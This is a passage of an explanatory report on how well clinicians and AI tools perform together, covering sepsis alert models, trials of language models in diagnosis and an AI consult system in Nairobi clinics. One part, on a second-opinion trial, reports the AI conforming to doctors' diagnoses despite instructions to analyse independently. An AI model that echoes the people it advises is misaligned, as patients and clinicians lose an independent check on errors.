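The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who opens an X-ray for one finding will see the others too. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew every case they received was difficult for the AI. No radiologist would routinely read the cases the AI handled alone, so a hospital would need to keep checking a sample of them.

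Some of the same researchers have since tested this approach on a different task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with help from the language model GPT-4o. Their method requires one measurement, V(x), which here means the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. If x is accurate, simply following the AI is right with probability

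max(x, 1 − x)

The AI should decide alone whenever its chance of being right is higher than V(x), the accuracy of people who see its confidence x. For example, if the AI is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident, and people who see that number are right only 90% of the time, involving them adds five errors per 100 statements.

The researchers used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results of a second experiment. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the other statements to people along with its assessment. Hiding the assessment made no significant difference, so most of the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. When people had to decide every statement, showing them the AI's assessment did help, and showing it as one of three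 levels worked about as well as giving exact probabilities.

The new study also explains under-reliance differently. The radiology study attributed it to radiologists giving the AI too little weight, whereas participants in the new study gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. If the newer explanation is right, showing experts how often they are wrong will help more than telling them how accurate a tool is. But the new study's participants were untrained people checking facts, so the explanation may not apply to radiologists.

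The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. People would still receive a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before, but the combined accuracy would be negligibly better than the AI's alone. As models improve, requiring humans to make the decisions in tasks like this will increasingly need a justification other than accuracy, such as accountability.

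### What 106 experiments found

The radiologists' failure to beat the AI was fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together.

The experiments used different measures, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

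g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large improvement), which is augmentation. But they performed worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no average synergy. A company that compares its staff with and without a tool can therefore find a real improvement and miss that the tool would have done better alone.

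The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with g = 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with g = −0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. The AI was equally accurate in both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
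| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Someone who can identify most birds can reject a bad suggestion, but someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for rejecting the AI's answers. This explanation is plausible, but their meta-analysis didn't test it directly.

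The radiologists in the chest X-ray study hardly improved with AI advice, although people in the pooled experiments usually improved a lot when working with an AI better than themselves (g = 0.74), without reaching the AI's level. One possible reason is that the radiologists already had strong opinions, based on much of the evidence the AI used.

The pooled averages mix doctors with students and online workers, many of whom had no expertise in the task, although the type of participant didn't significantly affect the result. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where people and AI together were less accurate than the AI alone. The results also varied enormously, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular tool.

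Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking or positive results. They argue that such a bias would favour studies in which people and AI worked well together, so it is unlikely to explain the negative result. This is a good defence of the −0.23 but not of the 0.64, which the same bias could have inflated.

About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, and in nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small, statistically insignificant gain over the better of the person or the AI alone. On tasks such as writing or making images, the combination also did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), but this difference could also be due to chance.

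### Whether explanations and confidence displays help

AI explanations and confidence displays had no significant effect in the meta-analysis, although designers often use them to improve reliance. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, even though they saw its exact probabilities.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of them tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The results were probably mixed because an explanation can make any advice more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. In some studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more of the AI's correct advice, but in three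 they accepted more of its wrong advice too. Two others found that explanations of wrong advice reduced trust.

Only two of the studies tested displays of the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not less experienced clinicians.

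Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice when they should and reject it otherwise. A hospital can measure this by counting acceptances of correct and wrong advice separately, because a single acceptance rate can't show whether clinicians are judging advice better or just accepting more of it. The evidence so far comes mostly from surveys and simulations. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, and 12 used simulated AI.

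Recent experiments outside medicine support this caution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. People's average confidence was similar across the three groups (5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale), and the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate than seeing only the AI's prediction did.

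Explanations worked better in the question-answering task in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). Those that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. People can check this kind of explanation. A doctor can likewise check a particular laboratory result that a tool cites, but a general account of how the model works gives her no way to tell whether the model is right about this patient.

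### What "human-AI teaming" studies measure

Many studies of this kind describe a person and an AI as a team. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming in full to see what each had studied. Seventy-four had looked like direct evidence based on their titles and abstracts, but 36 of those were not. Of the 27 papers about one person and one AI, 14 still used words such as "team" or "collaboration".

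The label "human-AI teaming" matters when someone uses these studies to plan hospital work, because it can cover both an endoscopist who gets AI advice on a video and an intensive-care team that coordinates with an AI. The endoscopist's results can't show whether colleagues share information properly or who takes responsibility when they disagree. The chest X-ray experiment has the same limit, because each radiologist worked alone.

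Shi and colleagues chose papers to cover different kinds of work, so their percentages don't describe the whole field, but only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether colleagues' opinions were independent. If a nurse and a doctor have seen the same score, their agreement may largely reflect that score, and a consultant who treats the agreement as separate evidence will double-count, as the radiologists did.

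## Hospital alerts for sepsis

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment double-counted evidence that they and the AI had both seen. Software that warns of sepsis can cause a similar problem. It reads records that doctors and nurses create, so it may warn a doctor about something she already suspects.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. It also cites evidence that adults whose blood pressure has fallen dangerously low are more likely to survive if they get effective antibiotics within an hour of staff noticing the fall.

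One of the most widely used models for predicting sepsis comes from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the second version of Epic's model clearly outperforms the first. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13–26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts have found that patients get antibiotics sooner, but the evidence that alerts save lives is weaker.

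### Why sepsis has no clear starting time

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis or when it began. Fever and a fast heartbeat are common in sepsis but also in other conditions. Blood cultures, in which a laboratory tries to grow microbes from the patient's blood, are slow and miss many infections.

Researchers therefore identify cases by applying rules to hospital records. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, as Wong and colleagues applied them in 2026, a patient has sepsis if two things happen close together:

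- Staff order a culture of blood or another body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics.
- A standard score of organ function worsens by two points or more.

The first condition depends on what doctors do. If nobody treats a patient's sepsis, she doesn't count as a case, so missing her doesn't lower the model's measured sensitivity. This is a form of the selective labels problem.

The official onset time can also be later than when a doctor would want to act. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Doctors on a busy ward might notice sepsis later than clinicians reading a summary, but a warning two hours before the official onset may still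 come too late to change much.

### How records become an interruption

An alert system works roughly like this:

1. The software collects information from the patient's record, such as age, past illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. Some models also use drugs and orders.
2. A model turns this information into a score. Epic's first version gave each item a weight and added them up, while the second combines many small decision trees. Both give scores from 0 to 100, which the system updates every 15 minutes.
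3. The hospital chooses a threshold. Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8 for the first version, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.
4. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, the system alerts someone. In the children's emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), the alert interrupted a nurse and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle" about the patient.

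A patient who stays for three days gets 288 scores, and a single high score triggers an alert. Long stays therefore create many chances for a false alarm.

### What the false alarms were like in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843 were septic. It therefore caught 33% of the septic stays (its sensitivity), and 12% of the stays it flagged were septic (its positive predictive value). It scored 0.63 on the ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance.

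The researchers also counted the septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or one in every 210 stays. We can use this to work out what a doctor would experience while looking after 210 typical patients:

- The system flags 38 of them, and 33 of these don't have sepsis.
- Of the five flagged patients who do have sepsis, four get timely antibiotics anyway.
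- Another nine patients have sepsis, but the system never flags them.

If each flagged patient takes five minutes to check, the doctor spends more than three hours to find one whose treatment was late. That might be worthwhile if it saved the patient's life, but the burden grows if the system keeps alerting. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports the researchers' estimate that clinicians who rechecked patients at every high score would have to evaluate 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

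Clinicians who see mostly false alarms may stop paying proper attention to the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Its effect on patients is simple to calculate:

share of cases the alert helps to catch = sensitivity × share of correct alerts that staff act on

If the sensitivity is 33% and staff act on half of the correct alerts, the system helps catch fewer than 17% of sepsis cases. Border officers can tolerate more false alarms than ward staff because separate staff do the secondary inspections. On a ward, the person who answers the alert usually has other sick patients to look after, and a false alarm can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

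Epic disputed the study. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. This is true, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

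### Warnings that repeat what doctors suspect

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture. The software factors in the order, and at 10:15 the patient's score crosses the alert threshold. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test on old records would count this as a correct warning 45 minutes in advance, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

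This is an example of leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information about the answer that wouldn't be available when the prediction was needed. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspected that data used by Epic's model "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input.

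*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra, Wiens and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. The study scored the first version of the model three times, each time counting fewer of its predictions. It treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as signs that clinicians had acted.

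| Predictions counted | Ranking score | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row shows the usual way to test such a model, but this test doesn't remove the leakage, because in 84.8% of sepsis cases clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria. In the third row, the model does no better than chance.

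Leakage probably explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions are also harder to make when the record contains less information. The researchers built a simple model that didn't use clinicians' orders, and its score fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. By this rough comparison, the difficulty of early prediction accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop, and only the other 0.06 suggests leakage. Whatever the cause, Epic's model was of little use to a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the problem.

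*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) supports this conclusion. In two county emergency departments, the model's first version gave a median warning time of zero minutes.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released the second version in 2022, partly to address these criticisms. Hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. The 2026 validation covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. The researchers compared the sites using whatever threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

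| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Ranking score before the criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ranking score before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. The new version's scores hardly fell when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, so leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than before. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

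The table also shows why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's results. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth has the best ranking score, but a larger share of its alerts are false than at Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at the specialist centres, which treat more complicated cases.

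The 60% figure also leaves out the 30.1% of Michigan's septic patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count. The model can't give a reliable score that early without one. If we count these patients as missed, the model catches about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.699).

Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, so alert fatigue remains a risk. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

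These results may be slightly too favourable, because the alerts were live during the study. An alert can lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths.

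### TREWS and the value of a quick response

Johns Hopkins University developed a rival called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. Clinicians who receive a TREWS alert evaluate the patient and record whether they agree that sepsis is likely. According to Scientific American, about 2,000 clinicians at five hospitals used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a 2022 study in which the developers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. If the quick response caused the difference, it saved about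 one life for every 30 patients who received it.

But all of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or missing ones, and patients who get a quick response may differ from the rest. Consider a hypothetical group of 200 patients for whom the speed of the response has no effect on the risk of death. Half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and half have unusual symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors quickly confirm 70 of the typical cases and 40 of the unusual ones. Of the 110 patients with quick confirmation, 15 die (13.6%), and of the other 90, 15 also die (16.7%). The death rate is about three points lower in the quick group only because a larger share of its patients had typical symptoms.

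The TREWS researchers adjusted for severity and symptoms, which removes some of this bias, but they could adjust only for what was in the records. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients. A randomised trial would avoid the problem.

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the commercial version of TREWS, made by Bayesian Health. In the evidence FDA (2026) published, the device flagged 185 of 233 septic encounters (79.4%). This missed the study's target, which required the whole confidence interval to lie above 80%, but the agency cleared the device on its overall performance. Of the 1,895 flags, 221 were correct (11.7%).

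HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports the university's claims that the tool detects sepsis hours before doctors do and has cut deaths by nearly 20%. The clearance figures don't measure either effect. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset, and the figures don't show how many flags came before a doctor suspected sepsis. The device also uses medications and orders as inputs, so it needs the kind of test that Kamran and colleagues applied to Epic's model.

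### What trials have found

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials. In an American emergency department, an alert that also notified a pharmacist reduced the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours among 598 patients with sepsis. Over the first 28 days, the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

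Both trials suggest that alerts can speed up treatment, but the trials were too small to show a moderate effect on deaths. A larger evaluation in London hospitals, summarised in ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*, reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among flagged patients. The summary doesn't describe random assignment, so other changes in care could explain some of the reduction.

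A more recent randomised trial, in two emergency departments, tested a language model that reviewed patients' records after treatment and gave doctors rapid feedback on their sepsis care. Clairyon (2026), the company that sells the system, reports that compliance with the official care standard was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it. Unlike an alarm, this feedback doesn't interrupt doctors during treatment, but it can only help later patients, and higher compliance doesn't necessarily mean that more patients survive.

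### Who should respond, and who should check

The American trial's alert went to a pharmacist as well as the clinicians, which may be part of why it worked, since a doctor can agree with an alert and still have to wait for the drug. If antibiotics are usually late because nobody has noticed the patient, the alert should go to someone who can examine her quickly. Another message to the doctor won't help much if the delay is in the pharmacy.

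The timing of alerts should depend on what staff already know. A hospital could stop sending them once a doctor has ordered both cultures and antibiotics, since repeating the warning then adds little. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note that clinicians often complain of alerts about irrelevant or familiar cases. Their study of intensive-care staff suggests that AI should focus on complex cases and offer information the doctor doesn't already have.

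The response to an alert should also depend on how reliable the alert is. When only one alert in five or ten is correct, a quick bedside check by a nurse makes more sense than giving antibiotics automatically. A hospital can interrupt clinicians only for the highest scores and put other patients on a watch-list. Clinics in Kenya have used colour-coded alerts for a similar purpose. Asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert, as TREWS does, also gives the hospital a record of how often they respond and how often they disagree.

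Finally, each hospital needs someone to check the model on its own patients before and after launch. Ideally, the model would first run silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians. The four health systems in the 2026 study couldn't run both versions silently because they already depended on the old alerts, so they switched to the new version and ran the old one in the background for comparison. This person should separate predictions made before clinicians acted from the rest when counting results, and should have the authority to change the threshold or turn the alert off.

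## Language models in diagnosis and primary care

A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to reply to whatever people type. Unlike a sepsis alert, which deals with one disease, it can comment on almost any part of a consultation, from a question the doctor forgot to ask to the dose of a drug. That breadth suits general medicine, where a patient could have any condition. It also makes the advice hard to evaluate, because there is often no biopsy or registry entry to show whether it was right.

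### Giving doctors a chatbot

The simplest arrangement is to give doctors a chatbot and let them use it however they like. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 American doctors and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources.

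Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases described real patients but had never been public, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored all of this, not just the final diagnosis.

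The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%.

So the doctors could often have gotten a better answer from GPT-4 than the one they submitted. Goh and colleagues suspect that the doctors didn't know how to ask for it. They had no training in writing prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once before. They may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The 92% is also uncertain because it comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. The confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors runs from 2 to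 30 points.

The same group ran a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, on treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. A two-centimetre spot in a hospital patient's lung may call for an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, a scan if they are reluctant to have an invasive test, or monitoring if they don't have long to live. Ninety-two doctors worked through five cases that revealed information in stages. This time GPT-4 helped. Doctors scored 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

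Surprisingly, the model helped more where the right answer was less clear. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors interacted with the model could explain the difference. Scoring probably explains part of the gain. The graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so longer answers tended to score higher. After the researchers adjusted for length, GPT-4's benefit fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. A separate rating of the answers' potential harm showed little difference between the groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

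Scoring that ignores unnecessary suggestions is a problem because language models make many of them. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study that gave 200 sets of clinical notes to 20 models. The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, against $97 for the doctors' own plans. The doctors had ordered no tests in about two thirds of the cases, and the models added tests to between 45% and 79% of those. But nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that guidelines recommend and the doctor had left out. A fair scoring scheme would reward those additions and penalize unnecessary ones.

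### A fixed procedure for consulting the AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the first trial's six cases and its marking scheme, but told doctors exactly when and how to consult the AI. They customised GPT-4 with written instructions alone and recruited 70 doctors. In one version of the procedure, the AI gave a second opinion:

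1. The doctor worked through the case with ordinary reference sources and wrote down her answers.
2. She pasted the case and her answers into the system. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering her answers, and to list five diagnoses and seven next steps.
3. The system then produced a synthesis. This showed which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both, and gave the evidence for and against each.
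4. She could discuss the case further with the AI, and then revised her answers or kept them.

In the other version, the doctor pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before giving her own. The synthesis was optional.

Doctors averaged 75% unaided, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87%, according to the paper's results; the 90% in its abstract is the median, 89.5%, rounded up. Doctors using the AI scored slightly below the AI's average, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore found augmentation, since doctors did better with the AI than without it, but no synergy, since they did not do better than the AI alone. Most of the earlier experiments in which the AI outperformed people had the same result.

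One way to compare these trials is to ask how much of the AI's advantage the doctors managed to use:

share of the gap closed = (doctor with AI − doctor alone) / (AI alone − doctor alone)

| Trial | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Goh, treatment | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 91% |
| Everett, AI second | 75% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
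| Everett, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | 83% |

These shares are rough. The first row uses medians and the others use averages, and each AI-alone score comes from 30 answers or fewer.

Everett and colleagues credit their procedure with the improvement over the first trial because the cases were the same and the AI alone did about as well in both. This is plausible, but no group in their trial used an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Doctors had also become more familiar with the technology. In the first trial, 16% used a language model at least weekly, while in the later trial 39% used generative AI that often.

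The unaided score is also an imperfect baseline because it comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's second opinion. Their improvement therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. They had watched a demonstration of the procedure, so they knew their first answers weren't final. The only randomised comparison was between the AI going first and the AI giving a second opinion. The difference was 3.0 points in favour of the AI going first (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

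The AI's second opinion sometimes made doctors' answers worse. Their final diagnosis and next steps were worth four points per case. After they saw the second opinion, this score rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%), by a single point in all but one. Improvements outnumbered declines by about four to one, but whether that is a net benefit depends on the cases, because abandoning a correct diagnosis of a dangerous condition could outweigh several better choices of test.

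This count is impossible for the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first, because they gave no earlier answer to compare with their final one. A hospital that wants to know how often a tool misleads its doctors needs to record their own view before they see the tool's, at least for a sample of patients.

### Anchoring in both directions

On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI is more persuasive before doctors have finished their own assessment. Being persuaded helped their scores because the AI usually did better than they did. The same anchoring would lower their scores on cases the AI gets wrong, but the study is a poor test of this because it used only six cases and the AI averaged 87% on them.

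The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctor's answers. The researchers took 29 cases from each version of the procedure and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, it had seen no doctor's answers, so they compared its list with the answers of a doctor from the other group. The list contained all three diagnoses in 3% of these cases, compared with 48% when the AI went second. For next steps, complete overlap was 24% when the AI went first and 52% when it went second.

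The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's input. But a language model produces each word from all the text it has received, including any text it has been told to disregard. Everett and colleagues also point to training. Companies tune models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

The AI's agreement is weaker evidence that the doctor is right if the AI has already seen her diagnosis. As a hypothetical example, suppose an independent AI lists the doctor's diagnosis 90% of the time when that diagnosis is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement then triples the odds that she is right. Now suppose the AI sees her diagnosis first and, as a result, includes half of the diagnoses it would otherwise have left out. It now lists 95% of the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones, so its agreement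 multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. It also leaves out 35% of her wrong diagnoses instead of 70%, so she gets half as many warnings when she is wrong. If she reads the synthesis as two separate opinions, she double-counts her own, much as the radiologists double-counted evidence they shared with the AI.

A developer can keep the doctor's answers from influencing the AI's without better instructions. The software can send the model the case without the doctor's answers in one conversation, then compare the two sets of answers in another. If the doctor also writes down her view before seeing the AI's, both opinions are independent. Among doctors who followed the instructions, cases took longer when the AI went second, averaging 723 seconds compared with 631 when it went first.

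The AI also left out the synthesis in 10% of the second-opinion cases, and different doctors could get different recommendations for the same case. In one case, its output wrongly described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever, which changed when the doctor objected. She could check the claim against the written case, but in a clinic the relevant facts may not be in the record unless someone has thought to ask about them.

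### Alerts in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats people without a doctor present. Its record system includes AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Each time an officer leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model's instructions include local guidelines and examples of what deserves each kind of alert. The reply takes one of three forms:

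- A green tick means that the model found no problem.
- A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up signals a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to change anything.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave advice only when officers pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early prompts also raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so the team relaxed the prompts.

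WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an alert that worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The alert directed her examination without making a diagnosis, which is perhaps the best use of a model that has only the information the officer types.

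### What happened to the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer would remember what she had learned from the AI when treating patients without it. Fifty-two officers had the AI, and 51 used the same record system without it.

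Researchers who didn't know which group patients were in telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each possible failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77), though this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

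The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the groups saw patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 of the patients and the other group 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
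| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened in Nairobi. The main analysis adjusted for clinic and officer, and the estimates for individual clinics favoured the AI at 14 of the 16.

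The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but its confidence interval includes no effect. WEMU reports it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that treatment failed for fewer patients in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible range at from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

### Good advice that officers didn't follow

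The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, together about 92%. It rated another 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their responses unjustified.

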